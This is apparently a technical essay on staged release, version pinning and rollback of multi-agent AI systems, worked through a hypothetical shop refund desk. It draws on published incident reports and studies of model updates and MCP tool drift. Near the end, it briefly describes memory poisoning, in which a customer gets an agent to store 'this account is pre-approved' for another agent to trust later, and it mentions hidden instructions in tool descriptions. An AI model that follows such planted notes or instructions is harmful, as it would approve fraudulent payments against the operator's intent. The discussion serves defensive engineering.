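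A canary release is the first stage at which the agents' mistakes can have real effects. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an operator can limit the new version's share of traffic, which customers it serves, which tools it may use, how many calls it makes and how much it spends. For an agent that only summarises documents, splitting the traffic may be enough. For one that changes records or sets off other processes, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or human approval of each action may be safer than letting it act alone. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a working agent. The refund desk could give the new version 1 percent of requests and have a human approve every refund it proposes. That would add fewer than 100 approvals a day to the roughly 600 large refunds that people already check. At 5 percent, it would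 add up to 470.

In a multi-agent system, each case has to run entirely on one version of the system. If the routing software instead chose separately for each of the five original agents, sending 5 percent of each agent's work to its new version, about 23 percent of cases would run on an untested mixture of old and new agents. Only one case in 3.2 million, or about one a year at this shop, would run on all five new agents.

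### How long a canary has to run

For ordinary software, Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends running a canary for a few hours to a day, because the aim is to catch acute problems such as a fivefold rise in crashes. For language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt 5 to 10 percent of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours, which is only a little longer and still too short to detect uncommon harm.

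Suppose the old version of the refund desk sends money to someone who shouldn't have it in 1 case per 1,000, and the shop wants to know if the new version does so in 3 per 1,000. If the old rate $p_0$ is known, and the shop accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the rise to $p_1$, the number of cases it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.052 + 0.070}{0.002}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}700$$

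A canary that receives 5 percent of 10,000 daily requests handles 500 cases a day, so this takes about seven and a half days. The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed for such rare events, and a simple count over eight days works better. Among 4,000 cases, a version as good as the old one would harm about 4 people and the worse version about 12. If the shop withdraws the new version at the eighth harmful case, it will withdraw a good version about 5 percent of the time and miss the worse one about 9 percent of the time.

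After 48 hours the canary would have handled only 1,000 cases, in which the good version would be expected to cause one harmful case and the bad version three. To keep false alarms under 5 percent, the shop could raise an alarm only after four harmful cases. It would then miss the bad version about 65 percent of the time.

Staff will look at the results every day, and Lonkar warns against doing this with a test designed for a single look. A fixed count avoids the problem because the total can only rise, so stopping as soon as it reaches eight causes no more false alarms than waiting until the end. A bad version would typically reach eight on the sixth day.

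If customers need five days to notice and report a misdirected refund, eight days is still too short, and the shop should wait about 13 days before widening the release. Having people read every canary case would remove most of the reporting delay, but at three minutes each it would take 25 hours of work a day. Software can count some warning signs within the hour, such as unusual patterns of tool calls, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists among its triggers for rollback.

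When harm is rare, a small canary harms about as many people as a large one before the shop detects the problem. Detection takes the same 4,000 cases whatever the share, and over those cases the bad version harms about eight more people than the old one would. A 1 percent canary would take 40 days to reach that number of cases. Starting small helps when faults are severe or reports of harm arrive slowly. If the new version mishandled one case in five, a 5 percent canary would affect 100 customers on the first day and a full release 2,000. So a sensible schedule starts very small for a day or two to rule out disasters, then moves to a share large enough to detect rare harm in a reasonable time. The wider stage can also detect smaller changes. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 requires about 41,000 cases, which would take nearly 12 weeks at 5 percent but a little over eight days at 50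 percent.

All of this assumes that the old rate is known and steady. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of canaries for models whose inputs are changing, since conditions then change during the comparison. Returned Christmas presents, for example, might double the error rate of both versions in January. The shop should assign cases at random and compare the new version with the old one over the same days, not with the old version's record from last autumn.

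If the shop made changes one at a time and waited 13 days for each, it could make about 28 a year. Engineers would probably start bundling changes, which makes faults harder to trace. It makes more sense to reserve the long wait for changes that could raise the rate of harm, and to give wording changes a short canary that checks only for severe faults. For emergency fixes, AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP01 Establish consistent configuration management practices* recommends immediate deployment when the current configuration is already causing damage.

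### Five deployments at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has published one of the fuller accounts of staged release for agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five customer-support agents. Language models first score each new version's conversations, using criteria the bank checked against human analysts' judgments, and the bank doesn't release versions that score poorly. For its card-delivery agent, the bank launched each of ten variants at 1 percent of traffic before increasing the share. The agents could hand a conversation to a human when they were unsure.

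| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with expert staff | Change in share of customers helped without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Gupta and colleagues attribute the one fall in self-service to temporary failures of requests to the model. They also found that card-delivery variants with better scores before release did better with customers. But the bank had already dropped the variants that looked weak, so nobody knows whether any of them would have done well too.

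A follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), adds a simulation stage before the canary. Language models played the customers and invented the tool results, so no bank system was involved. Across four versions already in use, the simulation identified the best and the worst but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers were also too wordy, with about 15 percent writing at least 200 words, compared with 0.1 percent of real ones. The simulation was still good enough to catch failed tool calls and narrow down 29 configurations of open models. The configuration the bank chose then raised self-service by 8.8 points in a live test, with no significant change in satisfaction.

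This is decent evidence that a large company can release agents in stages and improve them quickly, but much weaker evidence about safety. Gupta and colleagues' main results don't include how often an agent took a wrong action, such as sending a card to an old address. They also omit the sample sizes, how long each version stayed at 1 percent and whether the bank had to withdraw any. Alcobaça and colleagues give sample sizes for two of the live tests (about 27,800 and 8,400 for self-service), but they acknowledge that the simulation doesn't test side effects or stored state. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for a harm rate, because a customer at the refund desk who received two refunds for one kettle would probably still give a high rating. Nubank's agents also worked alone and made no irrevocable decisions about credit, so we can learn little from their record about systems in which several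 agents send money.

### Tasks already under way

Even a careful canary release can go wrong at the moment of the switch, because the 40 or so refund requests open then have each already been through some of the old agents.

To avoid disrupting agents in the middle of their work, the Claude Research team kept old and new versions running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* calls this a "rainbow" deployment. Many teams that run websites instead use a "blue-green" deployment, setting up a complete second copy of the system and switching all traffic to it at once. A rainbow deployment allows for more than two versions at a time. *Announcing Worker Versioning Public Preview*, from Temporal, whose software manages long-running tasks, points out that a bug or two quick releases in a row can easily leave three or more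 versions in use.

Without this separation, agents of different versions end up exchanging work. Anthropic found that small changes to its lead agent could unpredictably change how subagents behaved, so a new lead agent with old subagents is effectively an untested system. van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, give an example that would fit the refund desk:

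1. A fraud tool rates a payment 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which means highly suspicious.
2. Before the agent acts on the rating, engineers release a more precise tool with a scale from 0 to 100.
3. The agent resumes with the old rating in its history and the new tool description in its instructions.
4. The model reads 8 out of 100 as nearly clean and lets the payment through.

If a manager approves a refund under one set of rules and the agent resumes under another, the system may apply the approval to something the manager never considered. This can happen without a crash and with a plausible decision in the log.

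Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend never changing a version after deploying it and keeping every case on the version where it started, even after a crash or a long wait. They write for Restate, which sells software for this, but the problem they describe isn't specific to its product. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* calls keeping a case on its original version "pinning". Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection* describes an old version as "draining" when it accepts no new cases but still has pinned ones open, and "drained" once the last one closes. The operator can safely switch off the old version only after it has drained.

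Pinning suits the refund desk well because nearly every case ends within a day. It works less well for an agent that waits a month for an approval, because the operator has to keep a month-old version running, with any security flaws discovered since. Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* acknowledges that neither pinning nor automatic upgrades suited agents that sleep for weeks between interactions.

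Pinning also covers only what the version contains. Old and new agents may still share a memory store, a customer database or an agent that another team runs. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* warns that changing an agent can break others that depend on it without its owners' knowledge. A simple precaution is to label messages between agents with their baseline's identifier and state units explicitly, as in "risk 8 out of 10". Ordinary software can then reject a message from the wrong version before a model can misread it.

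### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

A faulty change is hard to find once several changes have reached users, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three separate changes. All three were in the product built around the model, unlike the serving faults the company reported in 2025, and customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

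| In effect (2026) | Change | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited the length of answers | Users of those models and of the new Opus 4.7 |

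The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, deliberately giving up some quality for speed. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and Anthropic eventually returned it to high. The tests had measured the loss in quality correctly, but they couldn't measure users' preference for waiting longer to get better results.

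The second change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to an idle session. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. That copy is gone after an idle hour, so engineers decided to delete old reasoning once at that point and send less text. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had started, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the temporary copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

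This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and staff who used the product themselves. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug inside the company. One affected how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

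The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the instruction. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic blamed the instruction's combination with other prompt changes, and ablation is useful here because it measures a line's effect with the rest of the prompt in place. However, it can miss two lines that do the same damage, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

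The timing made these faults harder to see. From 26 March to 7 April, two were active at once and affected different people. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, anyone with a resumed session still had a forgetful agent, so the fix could easily have seemed not to work. The third change arrived on the same day as a new model, which gave users an obvious but wrong explanation. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that early reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

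InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms are consistent with Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm every claim in the audit. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that people notice poor work in a conversation, but in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden until three tasks later. This applies directly to systems in which another agent reads the output.

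Anthropic announced these controls:

- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- The company's automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a retrial, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it had the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, with continuing ablations and better tools for reviewing and auditing prompts.
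- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a broader set of tests, a gradual release and a "soak period", during which it runs for a while before going further.

These are sensible, but the last one depends on someone recognising the risk. The engineers behind the deletion bug thought they were improving efficiency, so they might not have put their change in that category. It would be safer to release every change gradually unless someone can show that this is unnecessary. Random assignment would also have helped separate the effects of overlapping changes. If each change had first gone to its own random 5 percent of users, Anthropic could have measured its effect by comparing that group with everyone else, even while another change was spreading. For the deletion bug, analysts would still have had to look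 at resumed sessions separately.

### What a rollback can't restore

Anthropic could reverse its changes by shipping another version, but this didn't change the code its users had written in the meantime. The lasting effects are greater when an agent moves money. AWS's target for restoring an agent's earlier behaviour is under five minutes, but the refund desk handles about 35 requests in five minutes, and restoring the old prompt doesn't recover any money already paid out.

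*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which an operator can restore only in part. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or person undoing the action must already have the power to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A mistaken refund usually fails the last two, because the shop can't simply take money out of a customer's account and the customer may already have spent it. A letter wrongly accusing someone of fraud fails the third condition as soon as that person reads it.

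Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. They classed 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. The ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and changed 73. Of those changes, 67 were towards "harder to undo", so the draft ratings may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

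Restoring a saved copy can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring the whole earlier file also erased whatever a colleague had written since the agent's edit. A more careful merge kept both people's work when they had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Restoring an agent's own saved state can instead cause a duplicate payment, as it did in all ten simulated trials in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

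The usual remedy for an irreversible action is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that records a compensating action for each action and applies them in reverse order when a task fails. If the refund desk ordered a replacement kettle and booked a courier before its task failed, the software would cancel the courier first, then the kettle order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail, for instance if the courier has already left. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed exposed any rollback mechanism.

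Memories are easier to overlook in a rollback than payments. Suppose the canary's fraud check misreads a translated message and notes that a customer "has admitted to a false claim". The shop rolls back that evening, but the note stays in the shared memory, and next month the old fraud check reads it and refuses a valid request. Restoring yesterday's copy of the memory would remove the note, but also everything the old version had since correctly learned from the other 95 percent of cases. If every note carries the identifier of the baseline that wrote it, staff can find the canary's notes and check only those. The rollback itself can also make notes wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) observes that an agent's memory of its surroundings may be out of date once someone has restored them.

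### A rollback checklist

The order below matters, because cases can keep going wrong while staff repair the earlier ones.

1. **Stop new work.** Send all new requests to the last known-good baseline. The person on call should have the authority to do this alone.
2. **Deal with open cases.** Changing the route for new requests leaves pinned cases on the faulty version. Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* asks whether each one has finished, whether it can safely start again and whether its records are corrupt. Never restart a refund case without first checking with the bank whether the money has gone.
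3. **Restore the whole baseline.** *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back a model together with everything it depends on. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, for example, it had to add an instruction to use tools before answering. Restoring only the old model would have created a pair that nobody had tested.
4. **Compare permissions in both directions.** Remove whatever the new version gained, including any passwords or access keys issued to it. Then check that the old baseline doesn't bring back a permission that someone has since removed for safety.
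5. **Cancel waiting approvals.** Ask the approver again, with information from the restored agents. An approval that the faulty version has already used must stay used.
6. **Check stored state.** Find the notes and records that the faulty version wrote, correct or remove them, and make sure the old agents can read the current format.
7. **List the outside effects.** Use the bank's and the mail system's records, since the agents' own accounts may be wrong. Give one person the job of deciding which payments to recover and which customers to contact.
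8. **Confirm that it worked.** Compare the running system with the baseline, send through a test refund above $200 to see that it stops, and plant a bad case to see that the monitor raises an alert. InfoQ mentions a Claude Code user who reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. An operator can settle that kind of question by reading the live configuration.
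9. **Write it down.** Lonkar suggests recording both versions' digests, the start and end times, the number of cases affected, the reason and any compensating actions.

AWS advises practising rollbacks every quarter, since a procedure that nobody has run in six months may no longer work. A useful rehearsal includes open cases, pending approvals and a few bad notes in memory, because these are harder to handle than restoring a prompt. Even in the purpose-built system described in *Governed Capability Evolution*, only 78 percent of rollbacks succeeded under sensor noise.

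## Changes made by others: model updates, tools and stored memory

A rollback reverses only the shop's own changes. Model providers and tool publishers also change the refund desk, and so do the agents when they save notes for later cases. Nobody submits these changes for review, and some don't affect any version number in the baseline.

### Model updates behind a fixed name

The best-known early example is Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou's comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023. According to Chishti and colleagues' summary, the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as the model returned it fell from 52 to 10 percent. By this measure, extra formatting marks around correct code would count as a failure. Those models are long out of date, but a formatting change could still break any system that passes one agent's output straight to another program.

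Anthropic now promises, in *Model IDs and versioning*, that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and that any update gets a new ID. This includes IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, which people often mistake for a pointer to the newest version. Some other names are pointers, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, which the company moved to a newer model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends other models for business use, and a baseline should never contain a pointer like this.

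The promise covers the weights but not all the software that runs them. Anthropic warns that it may change how it routes requests, screens them for safety and picks each next word. If a stable model starts behaving differently, the company considers such a change the most likely cause.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults of this kind. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally increased that share. It peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

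The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so a reply to an English question could contain Thai characters. The third came from a rewrite of the code that chooses words. Engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the problem it worked around, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

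Anthropic was already using benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, but these missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers in its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

A customer would have struggled to find the first fault with general tests. Suppose each refund takes ten model calls. If the fault affected 0.8 percent of calls independently, $1 - 0.992^{10}$, or about 8 percent of cases, would include at least one affected call. If those cases went wrong 10 percent of the time instead of 5, the shop's overall error rate would rise from 5 to 5.4 percent. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, detecting that rise would take about 53,000 cases before the change and as many after it, and someone would have to judge every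 decision. Checking for specific symptoms takes far less work. Ordinary software can flag the first Thai character in a reply to an English customer, and Anthropic now tests its own releases for unexpected characters.

Corrections can arrive in the same way. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, worse at understanding images. The models' names did not change. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund desk had tested GPT-6 Luna on photos of broken kettles before the fix, its results would have been out of date.

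Many teams also build on a provider's agent software, which adds its own prompts and defaults around the model. Anthropic reported that the three faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents. A team that pinned the model but let the kit update itself could have received all three. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed its Agents API to shorten long conversations in the background by default, which may use more tokens. An operator can avoid surprises like this by explicitly setting every value it relies on, even when the current default is right.

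### How long a pinned model lasts

Pinning means naming one exact version and staying on it until someone approves a move. It prevents a provider from swapping the model, but only until the provider switches the old one off. The minimum notice periods come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
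| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT-Image-2: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: notice on 5 November 2026, shutdown on 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI may give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although neither looks like a specialised variant. Operators should therefore plan around the listed shutdown dates, which software can read automatically, rather than the general policy. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own dates for Claude models, so customers of those services have to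 check the dates there.

Sixty days' notice is enough if the shop starts at once. The 13-day canary described earlier would leave more than six weeks for testing the new model and adjusting prompts. With two weeks' notice, the same canary would leave one day. The shop should keep preview models out of the refund desk unless it can do without them at short notice.

After a model's retirement date, requests to it fail. An engineer may have named a fallback model that takes over automatically, but then 10,000 decisions a day could move overnight to a combination nobody has tested. The fallback belongs in the baseline and needs the same tests as the main model.

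A replacement model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. The refund desk's manifest sets its main model's temperature to 0.2. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. Even under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any value other than the default. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures either. The shop would therefore have to change the model and its sampling settings together, and couldn't test their effects separately.

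Providers also retire storage features. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompts, which let customers store prompts on its servers. A team should keep its own copy of everything in its baseline, including the tests.

Pinning a model version also delays improvements. A company that keeps each model until it is retired misses improvements in newer ones, such as better resistance to hidden instructions, and then has to adapt all its prompts by a deadline. It could avoid both retirement and unannounced serving changes by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, but it would then have to detect serving faults itself, such as routing errors or stray Thai characters in the output.

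### Tools that change under the same name

An MCP server is a program that offers agents one or more tools, and anyone can list one in the public MCP registry. If the fraud check uses a courier company's server to find out whether a parcel arrived, the courier can change that server at any time.

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the full registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, software packages and network addresses with those of the next.

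Just over half of the 8,900 servers had changed something. 40.6 percent had at least one "silent" change, where the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. And 370 servers, or 4.2 percent, kept their name but moved to a different host (the machine that receives an agent's requests). If the courier's server did this, customers' details could start going to another company, and MCP would not notify the shop.

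The 40.6 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, partly because about nine in ten of those servers had a reworded description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) notes that the registry limits this text to 100 characters. Each change also came with a new version record, so anyone who compared the records could have seen it. Kraishan thinks most of the host moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

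Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. This could help a team choose between two servers, but it is only a correlation, and careless publishers may both make silent changes and leave weaknesses in their servers. Only 56 percent of the 294 security scanner findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

Bharti tracked the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from April to July 2026. Three quarters of the servers never changed. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries had changed in some way and 3.3 percent had a new description. These results are closer to the census than they seem, because the servers that Kraishan saw change make up 21 percent of the whole registry. Most servers had only one version, so Kraishan had nothing to compare.

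Five percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of the changes. On a typical day, about 1.5 percent of entries changed. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, $1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30}$, or 36 percent, would have changed within 30 days, three times the actual figure. Even so, a system that used ten servers chosen at random would have a 72 percent chance of at least one changed entry within a month. New servers change most often. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week to 7 in the tenth, so it may be worth waiting a couple of months before adopting a new server.

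Neither dataset includes changes to tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. A tool definition is the name, description and input format that a live server sends. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5 percent had changed by the latest version and 22.1 percent were gone. They also called 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 73 to 52 percent.

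They then tested whether such changes harm agents. They gave 12 models 201 tasks that used 123 servers, and had another model edit the servers' code in up to five rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions working. A language model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77, and three weaker models improved slightly. Adding tools and rewording descriptions lowered scores much more than removing tools. In one example, an agent had found every train from Beijing to Shanghai by giving a tool the city names. After the tool's description was edited to mention station codes, the agent looked up the codes and searched between just two stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although the old request would still have worked.

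Liu and colleagues also present a comparison of real server versions as confirmation, but the agents unexpectedly scored 4 to 12 percent lower on old versions than on current ones. The tasks presumably came from the current versions, so the result suggests that agents do best with the version a task was written for, not that updates make them worse. This is still a reason for caution at the refund desk, where engineers have fitted the prompts to the current tools.

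A tool can also behave differently while its recorded version stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 real servers answered a fixed set of requests, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks with every server version pinned. The answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimately new content. A fourth tool recommends pages of AWS documentation, and by day 55 its answers differed from the recorded ones as much as the measure allowed. The other three changed because their software accepted a range of versions of one library, and a reinstall brought in a newer version that worded its error messages differently. None of the seven showed signs of malice.

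### Approving a tool and checking that it stays the same

If a tool runs on the shop's own machines, staff can pin it by recording the exact version and digest of its package and of every library it uses. Pinning the libraries would have prevented the three changes after a reinstall. If someone else runs the server, the shop can pin only the host. The main drawback of pinning is that security fixes arrive late. If staff review their pins every quarter, a new fix waits about 45 days on average, so somebody has to watch for security notices between reviews and test those updates first.

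Software can detect changed tools by hashing their definitions. At approval, it computes a hash of each tool's name, description and input format, using what the live server sends rather than the registry's summary. It recomputes the hash whenever an agent loads its tools, and blocks any tool whose hash has changed. Checking only when the agent starts may not be enough, because since October 2026 OpenAI customers have been able to replace the tools of a running session, and new MCP servers take effect at the next model call.

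Comparing digests covers every server with almost no effort, so there is little need to save work by rechecking mainly the servers that have changed before. When Bharti tested that approach on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20 percent of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, because few servers had any earlier changes.

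But a digest changes whether an edit corrects a comma or adds an instruction to send data elsewhere, so someone has to review every edit. Most will be harmless. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none, though the search could miss disguised ones. Reviewers should still rerun the tests after an innocent edit, since such edits caused the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

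**Probing behaviour.** A digest of the definition also misses changes in what the tool does. ProbeID, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, checks the answers directly:

1. While the tool is trusted, send it up to 512 valid requests and store the answers, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps.
2. Later, send it a random selection of the same requests. Keep the selection secret so that a dishonest tool can't prepare for it.
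3. Score how much each answer differs from the stored one, from 0 to 1, and take the average.
4. Block the tool if the average is above a set limit.

If a tool answers a share $\phi$ of requests differently, the chance that $m$ random probes include at least one of them is $1 - (1-\phi)^m$. With 32 probes, the chance is 81 percent if the change affects one request in 20, but only 28 percent if it affects one in 100. The limit in the last step can make the method even less sensitive. In a separate test that used every stored request, a change to one answer in 20 went undetected for 14 of 22 tools.

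Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a working agent after replacing some of its tools with faulty copies. Without probing, the agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check, which affected 15 of 16 tasks. With probing, it received wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, which affected 9 tasks. Every run had a perfect task-success score, with or without the faulty tools, so a team that watched only whether tasks finished would not have noticed the errors. The errors that remained with probing came from two tools that answered every probe normally. One depended on data that the probes never created, and the other accepted only seven different test requests.

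A full check takes up to 512 calls, which can mean several minutes on a slow remote tool. It is safe only for read-only tools or tools with a test environment, so the shop should not run it on a live payment tool. It also can't detect a tool that gives correct answers while copying customers' data elsewhere. The check blocks some legitimate updates too, and in tests one version blocked every legitimate update that changed the tool's answers. For the courier's tool, the shop could reduce false alarms by asking only about parcels that arrived months ago, since those answers should no longer change.

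**Fresh approval.** When any of these checks blocks a tool, a person has to decide whether to accept the new version. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever a server moves to a different host. The request should show the old and new definitions side by side, the test results and the owner of any new host. If live definitions change as often as the descriptions Bharti measured, a company with ten servers would face this decision about once every three months, and one with 300 servers about ten times a month. The real rate may well be higher, because a publisher can edit a live definition without changing the registry.

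While a change awaits approval, a pinned local tool can keep running in its old version, but a remote tool usually has no old version to return to. Suppose a fifth of refund requests concern missing parcels, and the courier rewords its tool description on a Friday evening. If nobody can approve the new text until Monday morning, about 5,000 cases will be waiting by then. The shop needs either someone on call who can approve harmless changes or enough staff to look up parcels by hand.

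### Notes and instructions that agents write for themselves

Many systems let an agent save notes after a case and search them before later cases. Some also let it edit skill files, which are written procedures it loads for a particular kind of task. The model receives both as text alongside its prompt, and may follow a sentence from either as readily as one an engineer wrote. A note can therefore have the same effect as a prompt edit without going through a change request, review or test.

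Suppose the fraud check receives several false claims about kettles in November and saves the note "Kettle claims are often false. Rate them high risk." In January the manufacturer ships a faulty batch, and the shop refuses honest customers' claims. Comparing the system with its baseline doesn't reveal the change, because the baseline doesn't include the notes themselves.

A shared memory also connects agents that have no link in the approved topology. If a customer gets the intake agent to save "this account is pre-approved", the fraud-check agent may read that months after the original case closed, even though the two agents can't message each other.

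Forbidding notes altogether would also hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues added a memory module to GPT-5.4, its score on the heavily edited servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. They did not test whether memory would have helped as much on the original servers. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning also shows how much an agent can depend on stored text. Neither case measures the harm from notes an agent has built up over months.

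The shop can measure this by running the same 1,000 past requests twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of today's. Staff first have to remove any notes about those requests from the copy, or the agents may look up the old decisions. Suppose 75 requests are approved with the empty memory but refused with today's, and 15 go the other way. Chance would rarely produce so uneven a split, and at 10,000 requests a day it would mean about 600 fewer approvals.

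An engineer can find the notes responsible by removing half of the stored notes, rerunning the 75 newly refused requests, and repeatedly halving whichever set still causes the refusals. With 4,000 notes, this takes 12 rounds and 900 runs. Like ablation, it works less well if several notes contain the same information.

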